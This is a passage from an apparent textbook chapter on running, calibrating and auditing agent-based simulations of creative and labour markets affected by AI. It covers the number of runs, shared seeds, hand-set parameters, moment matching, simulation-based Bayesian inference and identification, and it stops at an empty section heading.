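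Descriptions of simulations leave out a great deal when a language model makes the agents' decisions. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 such simulations and found that none fully specified its main request to the language model. They also rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents try to agree on one of two letters. The original instructions ask the language model to answer as an outside observer, and 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When they asked it to answer as a player, all 20 runs settled on M.

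### How many runs are enough?

In the same experiment, six other changes, such as listing an agent's memories in a different order, were each followed by between 6 and 11 of 20 runs settling on M. With so few runs, those differences could easily be chance. Downes and colleagues would have needed nearly 400 runs of each version to distinguish reliably between a true rate of 35% and one of 45%.

*Agent-Based Modelling* (Shoukat and Moghadas, 2020) describes each run as a small theorem, because the result follows with certainty from the rules and the inputs, including the seed. One run in which AI drives out every illustrator therefore proves that the rules allow this outcome, but it does not show whether the outcome occurs in 1% of runs or 99%.

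The number of runs needed to estimate an average depends on how much the runs vary. The *standard deviation*, $\sigma$, measures how far a typical run falls from the average of all runs. The *standard error* measures how far the average of $M$ runs typically falls from the average of infinitely many, and equals $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. Halving it takes four times as many runs. A modeller can estimate $\sigma$ from a few dozen trial runs and then calculate $M$. If $\sigma$ is 3 and the average should be accurate to within about 0.5, two standard errors must equal 0.5, which takes 144 runs.

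*Consistency analysis*, a method from biology, lets a modeller decide how many runs to use without choosing a margin in the outcome's own units. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019) describe it in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*. The modeller makes 20 sets of one run each, then 20 sets each of 5, 50, 100 and 300 runs, for a total of 9,120 runs. At each set size, she compares the first set with each of the other 19 by calculating the chance that a random run from one set gives a higher result than a random run from the other, counting ties as half. This chance is 0.5 for identical sets. The number of runs to use is the smallest set size at which all 19 values fall between 0.44 and 0.56.

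This method has a serious drawback for market models. It considers only which result is higher, not by how much. If the outcome is income, where exact ties are rare, the method will usually give an answer of 300 and sometimes 100, whether incomes barely change between runs or vary widely. Working from the standard error takes less computation and accounts for how much precision the question needs.

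Results also vary more when there are few agents. Suppose each creator independently has a 30% chance of leaving. With 50 creators, as in Zhang and Zhang's simulation, the share who leave will usually be between about 17% and 43%. With 5,000, it will usually be between 29% and 31%. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in simulated epidemics among 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people.

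Creators in a market are not independent, however. Where the platform ranks works by popularity, one lucky early sale can change everybody's income, so adding agents may reduce the variation more slowly. Adding creators without adding buyers also changes the market itself by increasing competition. Making more runs avoids this problem. If the real market has only 50 sellers, the variation between runs is part of the result, because that market may really be unpredictable.

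### The gain from using the same seeds

The effect of AI is a difference between two runs, and using the same seed for both can make that difference much less variable. Let $Y^{(1)}$ be illustrators' average income with AI and $Y^{(0)}$ their income without it. Their averages over all seeds are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and their standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. For any one seed, the difference between the two runs misses the average difference by

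$$\left(Y^{(1)}-\mu_1\right)-\left(Y^{(0)}-\mu_2\right).$$

The *variance* is the average of the square of this quantity. Squaring gives the square of each bracket, which average $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, minus twice their product. The product averages $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two incomes, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(Y^{(1)}-Y^{(0)}\right)=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

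If the runs with and without AI use different random seeds, their results are uncorrelated. If they share a seed, chance events that help illustrators, such as many buyers turning up, tend to help them in both runs, so subtracting one result from the other cancels much of the luck.

Suppose both standard deviations are 3, in hundreds of dollars a month, and the modeller makes 30 pairs of runs, as one labour-market study does. With different seeds, the variance of the difference is 9 + 9 = 18, and the standard error is $\sqrt{18/30}$, or 0.77. If the runs in each pair share a seed and their results have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 18 − 14.4 = 3.6, and the standard error is $\sqrt{3.6/30}$, or 0.35. To get the same precision with different seeds, the modeller would need 150 pairs.

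Using the same seed helps only if the random numbers stay matched between runs. Once AI changes the order of events, the correlation between paired runs can fall to zero or become negative. According to Buffalo and colleagues, using the same seed can then make the estimate less precise than using different seeds. The modeller should therefore calculate the standard error from the 30 differences, without assuming a correlation.

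Klein and colleagues measured how much matching every random draw improves on merely starting from the same seed. When 5% of people in their simulated epidemic were vaccinated, matching every draw took less than a tenth as many runs to reach the same precision. When 90% were vaccinated, it took only about 20% fewer runs. In a simulation of an HIV programme, the advantage also shrank over the decades as the programme's effects reached most of the population. Matching every draw will therefore probably help more with a small change in a platform's fee than with the arrival of AI, which can alter almost every sale.

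### What a confidence interval leaves out

Researchers usually report the average effect with a 95% *confidence interval*, which extends about two standard errors either side of the average. If AI lowers income by 1.0 on average in the example, the interval for the loss is about 0.3 to 1.7 with the same seeds. With different seeds it is about −0.5 to 2.5, which includes zero. If the modeller repeated the exercise many times with new seeds, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average that the program would give over infinitely many runs.

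The interval measures uncertainty about the average difference, and outcomes in a single market vary more widely. The differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so in roughly three pairs out of ten, illustrators earn more with AI than without it. More runs would narrow the interval but would not change that proportion.

The interval also doesn't measure whether the model is right. An extra survey answer adds information about the world, but an extra seed only adds information about the program. With 3,000 pairs, the interval in the example would shrink to about 0.07 either side, even if the program had a bug or the illustrators' exit rule was nothing like real behaviour. With enough runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant.

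In the congestion example, AI's market share depends heavily on how sensitive buyers are to clutter. By running more seeds, a modeller could make the interval for any given sensitivity as narrow as she liked, but she couldn't learn how sensitive real buyers are, because she sets the sensitivity before the first run.

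## What happens when parameters are chosen by hand?

Modellers often set parameters by judgement because nobody has measured the quantities they need. This is a reasonable start, but the results may reflect little besides the modeller's own choices. Zhang and Zhang's 2026 model is a good one to audit because they list their parameter values, give a reason for each and describe how they searched for some of them.

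### The values and the reasons for them

| Parameter | Value | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of AI work | 5% of human cost | Running an AI model costs about 5% as much as skilled labour |
| Highest quality of AI work | 65% of human quality | AI is good at structure but weaker at original ideas |
| AI's technical learning rate | 0.12 | Rapid progress in syntax and logic |
| AI's creative learning rate | 0.025 | Slow progress in original work |
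| Humans' rate of adaptation | 0.008 | Retraining is slow and difficult |
| Buyers' sensitivity to clutter, $\beta$ | 2.0 | Searching is hard; "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare" |

Most of these reasons support setting a value higher or lower, but not the specific number chosen. If AI is weak at original ideas, its quality limit should be below 100%, but it could be 40% or 90%. Zhang and Zhang cite no measurement for any of the six values.

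Measurements relevant to two of the hand-chosen parameters did exist, at least for prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of writing programmes and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. For 30 of the authors, they also *fine-tuned* ChatGPT, or trained it further, on the author's complete works. Fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words of raw text typically cost $81, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a novel of that length. This excludes the work of turning raw text into a publishable book. The figures imply a human fee of about $27,000, so setting the AI cost at 5% of that fee would leave nearly $1,300 for editing. The 5% may therefore be about right for a finished novel, though it is far too high for raw text.

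The quality limit is harder to defend. In blind comparisons, general readers preferred the writing quality of the fine-tuned AI about 70% of the time, and readers with graduate training in writing did so about 58% of the time. The trained readers had strongly preferred human work when the AI had only been given instructions and examples. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. Short passages are easier to write than novels, and preferences don't measure quality on Zhang and Zhang's scale, but readers should seldom have preferred AI work if it really had 65% of the quality of human work.

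The exact limit matters a lot. In the earlier purchase example, where tastes run from 0 to 3, raising AI quality from 0.65 to 0.70 would leave human creators with no buyers if prices stayed the same.

### A search for survivors

Zhang and Zhang used a *genetic algorithm* to set three of the simulation's parameters: the exit threshold, the entry rate and AI's creative learning rate. A genetic algorithm starts with many combinations of values, runs the simulation with each and scores the results. It keeps the best combinations, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats the process. The score here was

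$$F = \alpha_1 S - \alpha_2\,|D_A - D_{\text{target}}| ,$$

where $S$ is the share of human creators who survive and $D_A$ is the amount of AI content. Some humans had to survive, and combinations that wiped them out before period 40 received a penalty. The paper does not give the two weights or the target for AI.

The final settings came from the middle of a group in which about 18% of human creators, or nine out of 50, survived. The 18% therefore depends partly on that choice. With other weights or another target, the search could have led to a different survival rate, so the figure can't serve as an estimate for any real market.

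The search also affected the paper's conclusion about skills. Creators who stayed in the market lost technical skill (an average change of −0.120) and gained creative skill (+0.148), which Zhang and Zhang present as evidence that people survive by moving into creative work. But the search rewarded human survival, and it could increase survival by slowing AI's creative progress. It could choose any creative learning rate for AI from 0.005 to 0.05, and the final value was 0.010, near the bottom of that range. In the final settings, AI improves ten times as fast at technical work as at creative work, so creative work is the obvious place for people to move. The paper doesn't report a run with the two rates swapped, which would be an easy test. If the survivors then moved into technical work, the finding would simply reflect the chosen learning rates.

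The temporary collapse is more likely to be a real finding, because the score did not reward it directly. The number of active human creators falls almost to zero between periods 40 and 60 and later recovers. The penalty for extinction before period 40 may still have influenced the timing. If almost nobody was left at the low point, most of the nine creators at the end must be newcomers or people who came back, so the recovery depends on the entry rate, which the search also set.

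### When tuning becomes circular

The inverted U is the clearest case of an input presented as a result. In Zhang and Zhang's model, total welfare rises steadily with AI content when $\beta$ is 0.5 and falls sharply at high levels of AI content when $\beta$ is 2.5 or more. They chose a $\beta$ of 2.0 to get a rise followed by a fall. The model therefore shows that more AI can reduce welfare if buyers dislike clutter enough, but it provides no evidence that they do.

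Choosing parameters to produce a particular result can be reasonable when that result has been observed. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure in economics. Modellers start from observed facts, such as the distribution of firm sizes, build a model, check whether it reproduces those facts, and only then use it to study policy. But nobody has observed welfare in a creative market rising and then falling as AI spreads.

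Climate scientists have argued about a similar problem. A common rule is that if modellers tune a model to match an observation, the match "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". Steele and Werndl (2013) quote this rule in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* and argue that it is too strict, because on a Bayesian view evidence supports whichever model made it more probable.

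Suppose a survey of a real market found that 18% of illustrators had survived. Model A has four possible settings, all equally plausible beforehand. One gives an 80% chance of that finding and the other three give it no chance, so model A gives it a 20% chance on average. Model B gives it a 5% chance under every setting. The survey is therefore four-to-one evidence for model A over model B, even if model A's modeller used the same survey to choose the setting.

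This defence is convincing when there is a survey. It does not help Zhang and Zhang, because their 18% came out of the program.

A search like theirs would be more informative if it looked for variety. Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015) argue in *Beyond Corroboration* that modellers should try to prove their models wrong as well as right. Their method also uses an evolutionary algorithm, but it rewards settings that produce patterns not seen before. Applied to the creative market, it might find settings in which every human leaves, nobody leaves, or AI fails to spread. An absurd result from a plausible setting would reveal a fault in the model, but a search for survivors discards such cases.

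### Conflicting settings and failed tests

It is also unclear which settings produced the results. Zhang and Zhang's main table and appendix are both presented as describing version 4.0 of the simulation, but AI's technical and creative learning rates are 0.12 and 0.025 in the main table and 0.10 and 0.010 in the appendix. The parameter for substitution between AI and human work is 0.85 in the main table and 0.45 in the settings for a separate dynamic model. Different models can reasonably have different settings, but Zhang and Zhang don't explain this change.

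The paper's figures for market concentration also raise questions. It uses the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, which is the sum of the squares of all sellers' market shares and equals 1 when there is only one seller. The paper reports a rise from 0.0174 to 0.1462, but the simulation starts with 53 sellers, for which the lowest possible index is 1/53, or 0.0189. Human creators end up with 16.4% of the market, and if the three AI models had the rest, the final index would be at least 0.233. Additional sellers could account for both figures, but the paper does not mention any.

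The caption on the graph of the collapse reads "Validation: 4/6 Passed". The paper does not describe the six tests or identify the two that failed, yet it repeatedly calls its results validation of its theory.

### The results, recomputed

Zhang and Zhang's main results come from the static part of the model. Before AI enters the market, 14.4% of consumers buy human work at a price of 2.32. After it enters, 12.8% buy human work at 2.00 and 35.4% buy AI work at 1.10. Several of the changes reported in the paper do not follow from these numbers.

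| | Before AI | After AI | Printed change | Recomputed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price paid | 2.32 | 1.34 | −72.3% | −42% |
| Share of consumers who buy | 14.4% | 48.2% | 2.35 times | 3.35 times |
| Human revenue per consumer | 0.334 | 0.256 | none | −23% |
| Total spending per consumer | 0.334 | 0.645 | none | +93% |

The average price weights each price by its share of sales:

$$\frac{0.128 \times 2.00 + 0.354 \times 1.10}{0.128 + 0.354} = \frac{0.645}{0.482} = 1.34 .$$

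This is 42% below 2.32. Leaving out the division gives 0.645, which is 72.2% below 2.32, and rounding could explain the remaining gap from the printed 72.3% fall in price. But 0.645 is average spending per consumer, including those who buy nothing, rather than a price. The matching figure before AI is 0.334, so average spending rises by 93%.

The error in the second row is simpler. The share of consumers who buy rises by 235%, which makes it 3.35 times as large, not 2.35 times.

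In the corrected figures, producers gain as well as consumers, although a caption in the paper describes a massive transfer from producers to consumers. Producers' gains, calculated by subtracting consumer surplus from total welfare, rise from 0.132 to 0.394. The human creators lose. With the paper's unit cost of 1.00 and commission of 15%, their profit falls by about 36%, while AI sellers earn more than three times what the humans have left.

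The sales figures also conflict with the paper's utility equation, which assumes that tastes are spread evenly from zero. For 14.4% of consumers to buy human work at 2.32, the keenest buyer must value it at 2.71. For 12.8% to choose human work over AI work costing 0.90 less, that buyer must value it 1.03 more than AI work, and so must value AI work at 1.68. The least keen of the AI's customers has 51.8% of the keenest buyer's taste, so she values AI work at only 0.87, and any penalty for clutter would lower that further. Yet she pays 1.10. The program probably uses a different equation, since its settings include a technical quality and a degree of substitution that are missing from the printed one.

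### What a hand-set model can show

The best defence of a model with hand-chosen parameters is that it can show something is possible, as Schelling's model of segregation did. One example refutes a claim that something cannot happen, no matter how the modeller found the example.

If the program is correct, Zhang and Zhang's results therefore show that under some settings, cheap AI drives out nearly all human creators before a few return, and that more AI can lower welfare if clutter bothers buyers enough. The results don't show that 18% of creators will survive, that a collapse is likely, or that people in general should move from technical to creative work. The paper's conclusion calls the findings "robust", which would require showing that they hold across many settings.

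The gap matters most when people base a policy on a model. In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) uses that name for models with doubtful assumptions whose conclusions people apply uncritically to the real economy. In *Chameleon models in economics*, Hatcher and Minford (2023) reply that economists should test such models against data instead of rejecting them for their assumptions. Their reply is fair, since every model has some unrealistic assumptions, but economists have to test a model before using it to give policy advice.

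Zhang and Zhang's proposed tax shows how much a hand-picked parameter can matter. The tax on each unit of AI output is $\beta\eta/(1+\eta D_A)$, where $\beta$ was picked to give a curve a certain shape. With $\eta$ set to 1 for illustration and AI's share, $D_A$, at 35.4%, a $\beta$ of 2.0 gives a tax of about 1.48 on a picture that sells for 1.10, which would probably end most AI sales. A $\beta$ of 0.5 gives a tax of about 0.37, which might not.

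### A case with a source for every number

Citing a source for each value may not solve the problem. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, Qian and Liu (2025) simulate AI's effect on output in China and the United States, and they document their values much more thoroughly. They conclude that the United States leads while AI assists human workers, but China could catch up and perhaps overtake it once AI produces independently.

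One model is described as agent-based but consists of formulas for a whole country's output. The formulas come from an earlier paper, Qian and Liu's *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025), which assumes no differences among workers or among AI agents.

Employment, capital and labour's share of income come from standard statistics. For many of the AI parameters, however, the source measures something else:

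| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capital that AI uses | 15% | 15% of Chinese firms had adopted generative AI |
| Initial number of AI agents in the US | 44.5 million | 28% of workers had used generative AI at work |
| Strength of AI's boost to human work | 0.55 | Programmers finished a task 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot |
| Response of that boost to more AI resources | 0.35 | A forecast that AI will add 0.1% to 0.6% a year to productivity |
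| Extra value from connecting AI agents | 0.07 | A study of LinkedIn |

A firm that adopts AI does not give it control of all the firm's capital, and a person who uses AI is not an AI agent. The value 0.35 is the midpoint of 0.1 and 0.6, which are annual growth rates in percent, but the parameter measures something unrelated. Qian and Liu also attribute the Copilot trial to Google, although Microsoft owns GitHub. They run the network simulation with 0.04 instead of 0.07.

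The Copilot figure of 0.55 has a large effect on output. With the values for China, the formula for AI assistance raises output by about 22% in the first year. Halving the Copilot figure would cut that gain to about 8%.

By the end of the 20 years, AI in both countries is almost fully mature, and the formula gives both the same boost from the same share of capital. The remaining American lead under AI assistance, about 0.2 percentage points, comes from labour's slightly larger share of income in the United States, although Qian and Liu attribute it to better infrastructure and more efficient collaboration.

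The most important value is AI's efficiency as an independent producer. Qian and Liu first calculate how productive people were in 2010. They then estimate what people would have produced in 2019 with the same efficiency and 90% of the 2019 capital, and credit the rest of GDP to AI. By this method, people produced about $8.7 trillion of China's $14.6 trillion GDP in 2019, and AI produced the other 40%. AI's share of US GDP is about 30%. These shares also include the effects of every other improvement in technology, education and management since 2010, as well as inflation, because the GDP figures are in current dollars.

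Qian and Liu acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the model's design and parameters. Whether China could overtake the United States depends heavily on this parameter. If AI had produced 1% of China's GDP in 2019, which is still generous, the same method would give an efficiency of about 12 instead of 483, and AI's output in every later year would shrink in proportion.

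## How can a model be fitted to data, and what can the data not settle?

Modellers can look up some parameters. A platform publishes its fee, and employment records show how often workers leave an occupation. But no record shows how long an illustrator will tolerate poor sales or how much a buyer dislikes clutter. Modellers have to estimate such values by searching for the ones that make the simulated market resemble the real one.

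### Matching moments

A *moment* is a summary of the data that the modeller wants the simulation to reproduce, such as the average price, the variance of incomes or the human share of sales. The standard way to fit a model to moments is a loop:

1. Choose the moments and calculate them from the real data.
2. Pick starting values for the unknown parameters.
3. Run the simulation with many seeds and average the same moments over the runs.
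4. Measure the distance between the simulated and real moments.
5. Change the parameters and go back to step 3, until the distance stops falling.

This is the *simulated method of moments*, which McFadden introduced in 1989. According to Zosh et al., many economists who use computational models turn to it first. The distance in step 4 is

$$\left(m_{\text{data}} - m_{\text{sim}}(\theta)\right)^{\mathsf T} W \left(m_{\text{data}} - m_{\text{sim}}(\theta)\right),$$

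where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the two $m$'s are lists of moments, and the matrix $W$ determines how much each mismatch counts.

The weights can decide which parameters win. Suppose that in the real market, human work has 71% of sales and the average price is 1.60. One setting of the model gives 65% and 1.80, and another gives 70% and 1.30. If both moments have a weight of 1, the distances are 0.044 and 0.090, so the first setting fits better. But this is mostly because prices are larger numbers than shares. Modellers usually give more weight to moments that the data measure precisely. If the standard errors are 0.02 for the share and 0.20 for the price, the distances become

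$$\left(\tfrac{0.06}{0.02}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{0.20}{0.20}\right)^2 = 10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\tfrac{0.01}{0.02}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{0.30}{0.20}\right)^2 = 2.5,$$

and the second setting fits better.

The choice of moments matters even more, and Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona warn that modellers often overlook it. In a labour-market model, for example, the unemployment rate and the spread of wages may contain little information about how hard people look for work or how each firm sets pay. Both are easier to estimate if modellers also include the length of job searches and the speed at which firms fill vacancies.

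The loop can also be slow. If a search tries 2,000 settings with 50 seeds each, and each run takes ten seconds, the search takes more than eleven days on one processor. Some modellers therefore fit a fast statistical approximation to the simulation and use it to choose which settings to try next.

### Bayesian fitting without a likelihood

The simulated method of moments produces a single best setting. Bayesian methods produce a probability distribution over settings, so they also show how uncertain the estimate is. The modeller starts with a *prior*, $p(\theta)$, which describes how plausible each setting seemed before she saw the data $y$. She then updates it to a *posterior*:

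$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The term $p(y \mid \theta)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability that the model would produce exactly these data with these parameters. It is easy to calculate for seven heads in ten tosses of a coin. For a simulated market, the modeller would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of purchases, price cuts and departures that ends in the observed sales, and there are far too many sequences to do this.

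*Approximate Bayesian computation* uses simulations instead of calculating the likelihood. In its simplest form, the modeller draws a setting from the prior, runs the model and keeps the setting if the simulated moments are close enough to the real ones. She might draw 100,000 settings and keep 400. The distribution of those 400 approximates the posterior. Requiring a closer match improves the approximation but means discarding more runs.

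The waste is a serious problem for slow models. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, report that earlier Bayesian methods typically need many hundreds of thousands of simulations, and need them all again for each new dataset. They recommend training a neural network to work backwards from data to parameters. The modeller draws settings $\theta^{(r)}$ from the prior, simulates data $x^{(r)}$ with each, and chooses the network's internal weights $\phi$ to make

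$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} \log q_\phi\!\left(\theta^{(r)} \mid x^{(r)}\right)$$

as large as possible. Here $q_\phi$ is the distribution over parameters that the network produces when it receives some data. The sum is large when the network gives high probability to the settings that really produced each simulated dataset. After training, the modeller feeds in the real data and gets a posterior almost at once. She can use the same network again next month, when new sales figures arrive.

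If a modeller cares about only one dataset, most draws from the prior are wasted on settings that produce data nothing like it. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) describes a sequential version of neural posterior estimation. After a first round of training, the next simulations use settings drawn from the network's current posterior for the real data. The network then trains on the enlarged set, with a correction because the draws no longer all come from the prior, and the process repeats.

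Their main concern is that a trained network can become inaccurate when the simulator changes. They tested four ways of updating an old network with a small number of new simulations, and none was consistently the most accurate. A modeller who trains a network on a market without AI and then adds AI sellers can't assume it still works.

### Do these methods find the right values?

Nobody knows the true parameters of a real market, so researchers test fitting methods on artificial data. They run a model with known parameters, treat the output as real data, and check how closely each method recovers the parameters.

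Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, did this for the simulated method of moments, GSL-div, MIC, and a Bayesian method that estimates the likelihood from the spread of simulated values. GSL-div and MIC compare the patterns in simulated and real time series instead of a few moments. The table shows the distance between the true and estimated parameters, so lower is better. Platt ran all but the Bayesian method with two search algorithms each, and the table gives the better result.

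| Test | Unknown parameters | Simulated moments | GSL-div | MIC | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple time series | 1 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Series with changing volatility, first set | 2 | 0.070 | 1.005 | 0.104 | 0.046 |
| Series with changing volatility, second set | 5 | 0.652 | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.168 |
| Random walk, date of a sudden break | 1 | 41 | 346 | 125 | 32 |
| Random walk, volatility before and after the break | 2 | 1.204 | 0.097 | 0.367 | 0.111 |
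| Stock market with rival trading strategies, first set | 2 | 0.159 | 0.557 | 0.804 | 0.152 |
| Stock market with rival trading strategies, second set | 4 | 0.245 | 0.211 | 0.852 | 0.290 |

The Bayesian method had the lowest error in five of the seven tests and was never far off, while the other methods sometimes failed badly. In the test of volatility before and after a break, the true values were 0.1 and 0.2, but the simulated method of moments estimated both at 1, the highest value allowed. Its moments summarised the whole series, so they did not separate the two periods. Fitting a model of a creative market to averages that span the arrival of AI could cause the same problem.

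GSL-div did best in that test, but Platt attributes this to luck. Its distance hardly changed over a large range of parameter values, and the other search algorithm stopped elsewhere in that range, with an error of 0.787. Such flat regions also help explain the Bayesian method's advantage. A search stops at one point, often an extreme value, while Platt's Bayesian estimate was the average of the posterior, which is the best choice for the kind of error he measured.

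Platt then tried the Bayesian method on a model of the British housing market with about 100 parameters. The method worked well when four parameters were unknown. When 19 were unknown, it estimated 11 to within 15% of the range searched and missed five by more than 35%. Guessing the middle of every range would get about six of the 19 to within 15%, if the true values were spread evenly. The method used only one time series, and more data would probably help.

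Carrella (2021), in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters*, compared nine estimation methods on 41 models to find a default that everyone could use, but each method was the best for at least one parameter. The most successful, a regression method called a random forest, was best for 77 of 226 parameters. Choosing the best method instead of the worst improved accuracy by 0.32 on average, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Running four times as many simulations improved it by only 0.04. All nine methods learn from one fixed set of random runs, so the study doesn't directly contradict Platt, but it gives good reason to doubt that his ranking would hold for every model.

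Carrella advises testing several methods on each new model, which takes little computation if the methods can share simulation runs. Testing five search-based methods on 500 artificial datasets, with 1,000 runs per search, would take 2.5 million runs. Five methods that learn from a fixed set of runs could all use the same 1,000.

### A neural network and a labour market

*Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) applies neural estimation to the 2021 model in which automation pushes workers from one occupation to another. It estimates three parameters: the rate at which workers lose their jobs, the rate at which vacancies open, and the probability that a worker stays in the same occupation. The largest version had 464 American occupations and covered about 78 years, with automation arriving in year 30.

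The occupations and the moves between them came from American data, but Lopes Alves and colleagues ran the model with its original parameter values to generate the employment history that they fitted the network to. The exercise therefore tests whether the method can recover known values, and its estimates are not evidence about how American workers respond to automation.

They report that the method recovered the original values, and they show this with plots of the posteriors instead of numerical errors. In a small version with ten occupations, they summarised the model's output either with ten standard statistics, such as the mean, variance and quartiles, or with summaries learned by a second network. The learned summaries gave much narrower posteriors around the true values.

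A narrow posterior is useful only if its width reflects the actual uncertainty. To check this, researchers repeat the test with many true values and record where each one ranks among draws from its posterior. If the posteriors have the right width, every rank is equally common. The standard statistics did well on this check. With the learned summaries, the true values ranked near the middle too often. Lopes Alves and colleagues conclude that those posteriors were too narrow, but this pattern normally means they were too wide. When posteriors are too narrow, the true values often fall outside them, and extreme ranks become too common. Either way, the learned summaries misstated the uncertainty, even though their plots looked better.

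Computer memory was another limit. Recording every move between occupations in 1,000 runs would have taken about 240 gigabytes, so the researchers could not fit the full American version to records of individual job changes, the most direct evidence on whether people stay in their occupations.

### Giving every agent a starting state

Besides fitting parameters, modellers must give every agent a starting state. They increasingly take these states from *microdata*, which are records of individual people or firms. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona say that this step can need more code than the model itself.

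The main difficulty is to get the combinations right as well as the totals. Suppose a market has 1,000 illustrators, of whom 300 work full time and 500 use AI. If the modeller assigns the two attributes independently, about 150 full-timers will use AI. But suppose a survey of 100 illustrators finds the following:

| | Uses AI | Does not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full time | 10 | 30 |
| Part time | 30 | 30 |

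Full-timers in the survey are less likely to use AI. *Iterative proportional fitting* keeps this pattern while matching the known totals. The program scales the rows to add up to 300 and 700, then scales the columns to add up to 500 each. Scaling the columns disturbs the row totals slightly, so the program repeats both steps until all the totals are right. This gives about 94 full-timers who use AI, rather than 150. If cheap AI work drives out people who don't use AI and have no other income, that difference could change the results considerably.

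For many models, the only data available are published totals. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used official statistics to create 1,000 simulated Chinese workers. They drew each worker's wage from a distribution around the average for that worker's occupation. These averages ranged from 77,584 yuan a year for manual work to 203,014 for managers. They then compared the simulated workers with the statistics, a check that many papers omit. Average wages were within 5% of the official figures, and all shares were within five percentage points.

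Five points is a loose standard for some of those shares, since the unemployment rate was only 4.6%. Hu and colleagues also made workers in their twenties three times as likely as the baseline to start unemployed. If a fifth of workers were in their twenties and everyone else kept the 4.6% rate, overall unemployment would be 6.4%. The rate for everyone else would have to fall to about 3.3% to preserve the total, and adjustments like this are why setting up a population takes so much work.

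Some of the starting states a model needs, such as each illustrator's expectations, aren't in any dataset. A common solution is to run the model until it settles and discard that period. But the simulation then starts from a settled market, which is a poor starting point if AI was already disrupting the real one. Koshelev, Ponomarenko and Seleznev (2023), in *Amortized Neural Networks for Agent-Based Model Forecasting*, avoid the need for individual starting states by training a network on simulated histories to predict future totals directly from past ones. However, a forecast of total sales can't show which illustrators leave the market.

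Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona classify models by whether the agents' own characteristics come from data, or only parameters that apply to the whole model. They also distinguish models that follow real time series month by month or quarter by quarter from those that only match summaries such as an average.

| | Only model-wide parameters from data | Agents' characteristics from data |
|---|---|---|
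| Matches summaries | Most models of whole economies before 2015 | A 2017 model of how disasters affect world trade |
| Follows time series | A 2019 model of a whole economy | The model of Austria with one agent for every person and firm |

They call a model data-driven if it belongs in any cell except the top left. The model by Hu and colleagues probably belongs in the top right, although its workers are drawn from published distributions rather than individual records. The classification describes how much a model takes from data, not whether its rules are right. For example, a model could start with a perfect copy of every illustrator in the country and still use an invented rule that makes them all leave after four bad months.

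### One market share, two explanations

*Identification* is the question of whether the available data can distinguish between different parameter values or explanations. A small example shows how the data can fail to do so.

A platform sells 100 human works and 300 AI works, and the human works take 71% of sales. Buyers choose by a *logit* rule, which is the softmax rule from the purchase step with a temperature of 1. Let $a$ be the extra utility buyers get from the quality of a human work, and let $w$ be the exposure of an AI work as a fraction of normal. The human share of sales is

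$$s = \frac{100\,e^{a}}{100\,e^{a} + 300\,w}.$$

One explanation is that human works are better. If $a$ is 2 and all works get equal exposure, the share is 739/(739 + 300), or 71%. Another is that the works are equally good but the platform shows the AI ones less. If $a$ is 0 and AI works get 13.5% of normal exposure ($w = 0.135$), the share is 100/(100 + 40.6), which is also 71%. Every combination in which $a - \ln w = 2$ gives the same share, such as a quality advantage of 1 with AI works at 37% of normal exposure.

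More sales data of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the 71% figure more precise. The simulated method of moments would stop at one of these combinations, depending on where the search began, and return it as the best fit. Approximate Bayesian computation would at least show the problem, because the settings it kept would lie along a curve from one explanation to the other.

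The difference matters when the platform changes its policy. If it gives all works equal exposure, the human share stays at 71% under the first explanation, falls to 25% under the second, and falls to 48% under the mixture. A model that fits past sales perfectly could therefore be wrong by 46 percentage points about the human share under the new policy.

Records of how often buyers saw each work would help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the platform made 1,000 sales and buyers saw each human work 1,000 times. If human works are better, they sell about 7.1 copies per 1,000 views and AI works sell about 1. If the platform hides AI works, both kinds sell about 7.1 copies per 1,000 views.

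Even these records could mislead if the platform shows AI works mainly to people who like them. The best evidence would be an experiment in which the platform shows a few buyers works in random order. Fifty sales would be enough to distinguish a share of 71% from one of 25%, though measuring a mixture accurately would take more sales. A past change in the ranking rule could serve the same purpose if nothing else changed at the same time.

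Such problems are common. In Carrella's tests, 10 of the 21 agent-based models had at least one parameter for which no method did much better than guessing the average. In a model of an ancient Pueblo population, for instance, the birth rate and the age at which women stop having children both affect population growth, so population figures alone can't separate their effects. The tests also assumed perfect data from a correct model, so real applications will probably have more such failures.

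### A good fit to the wrong model

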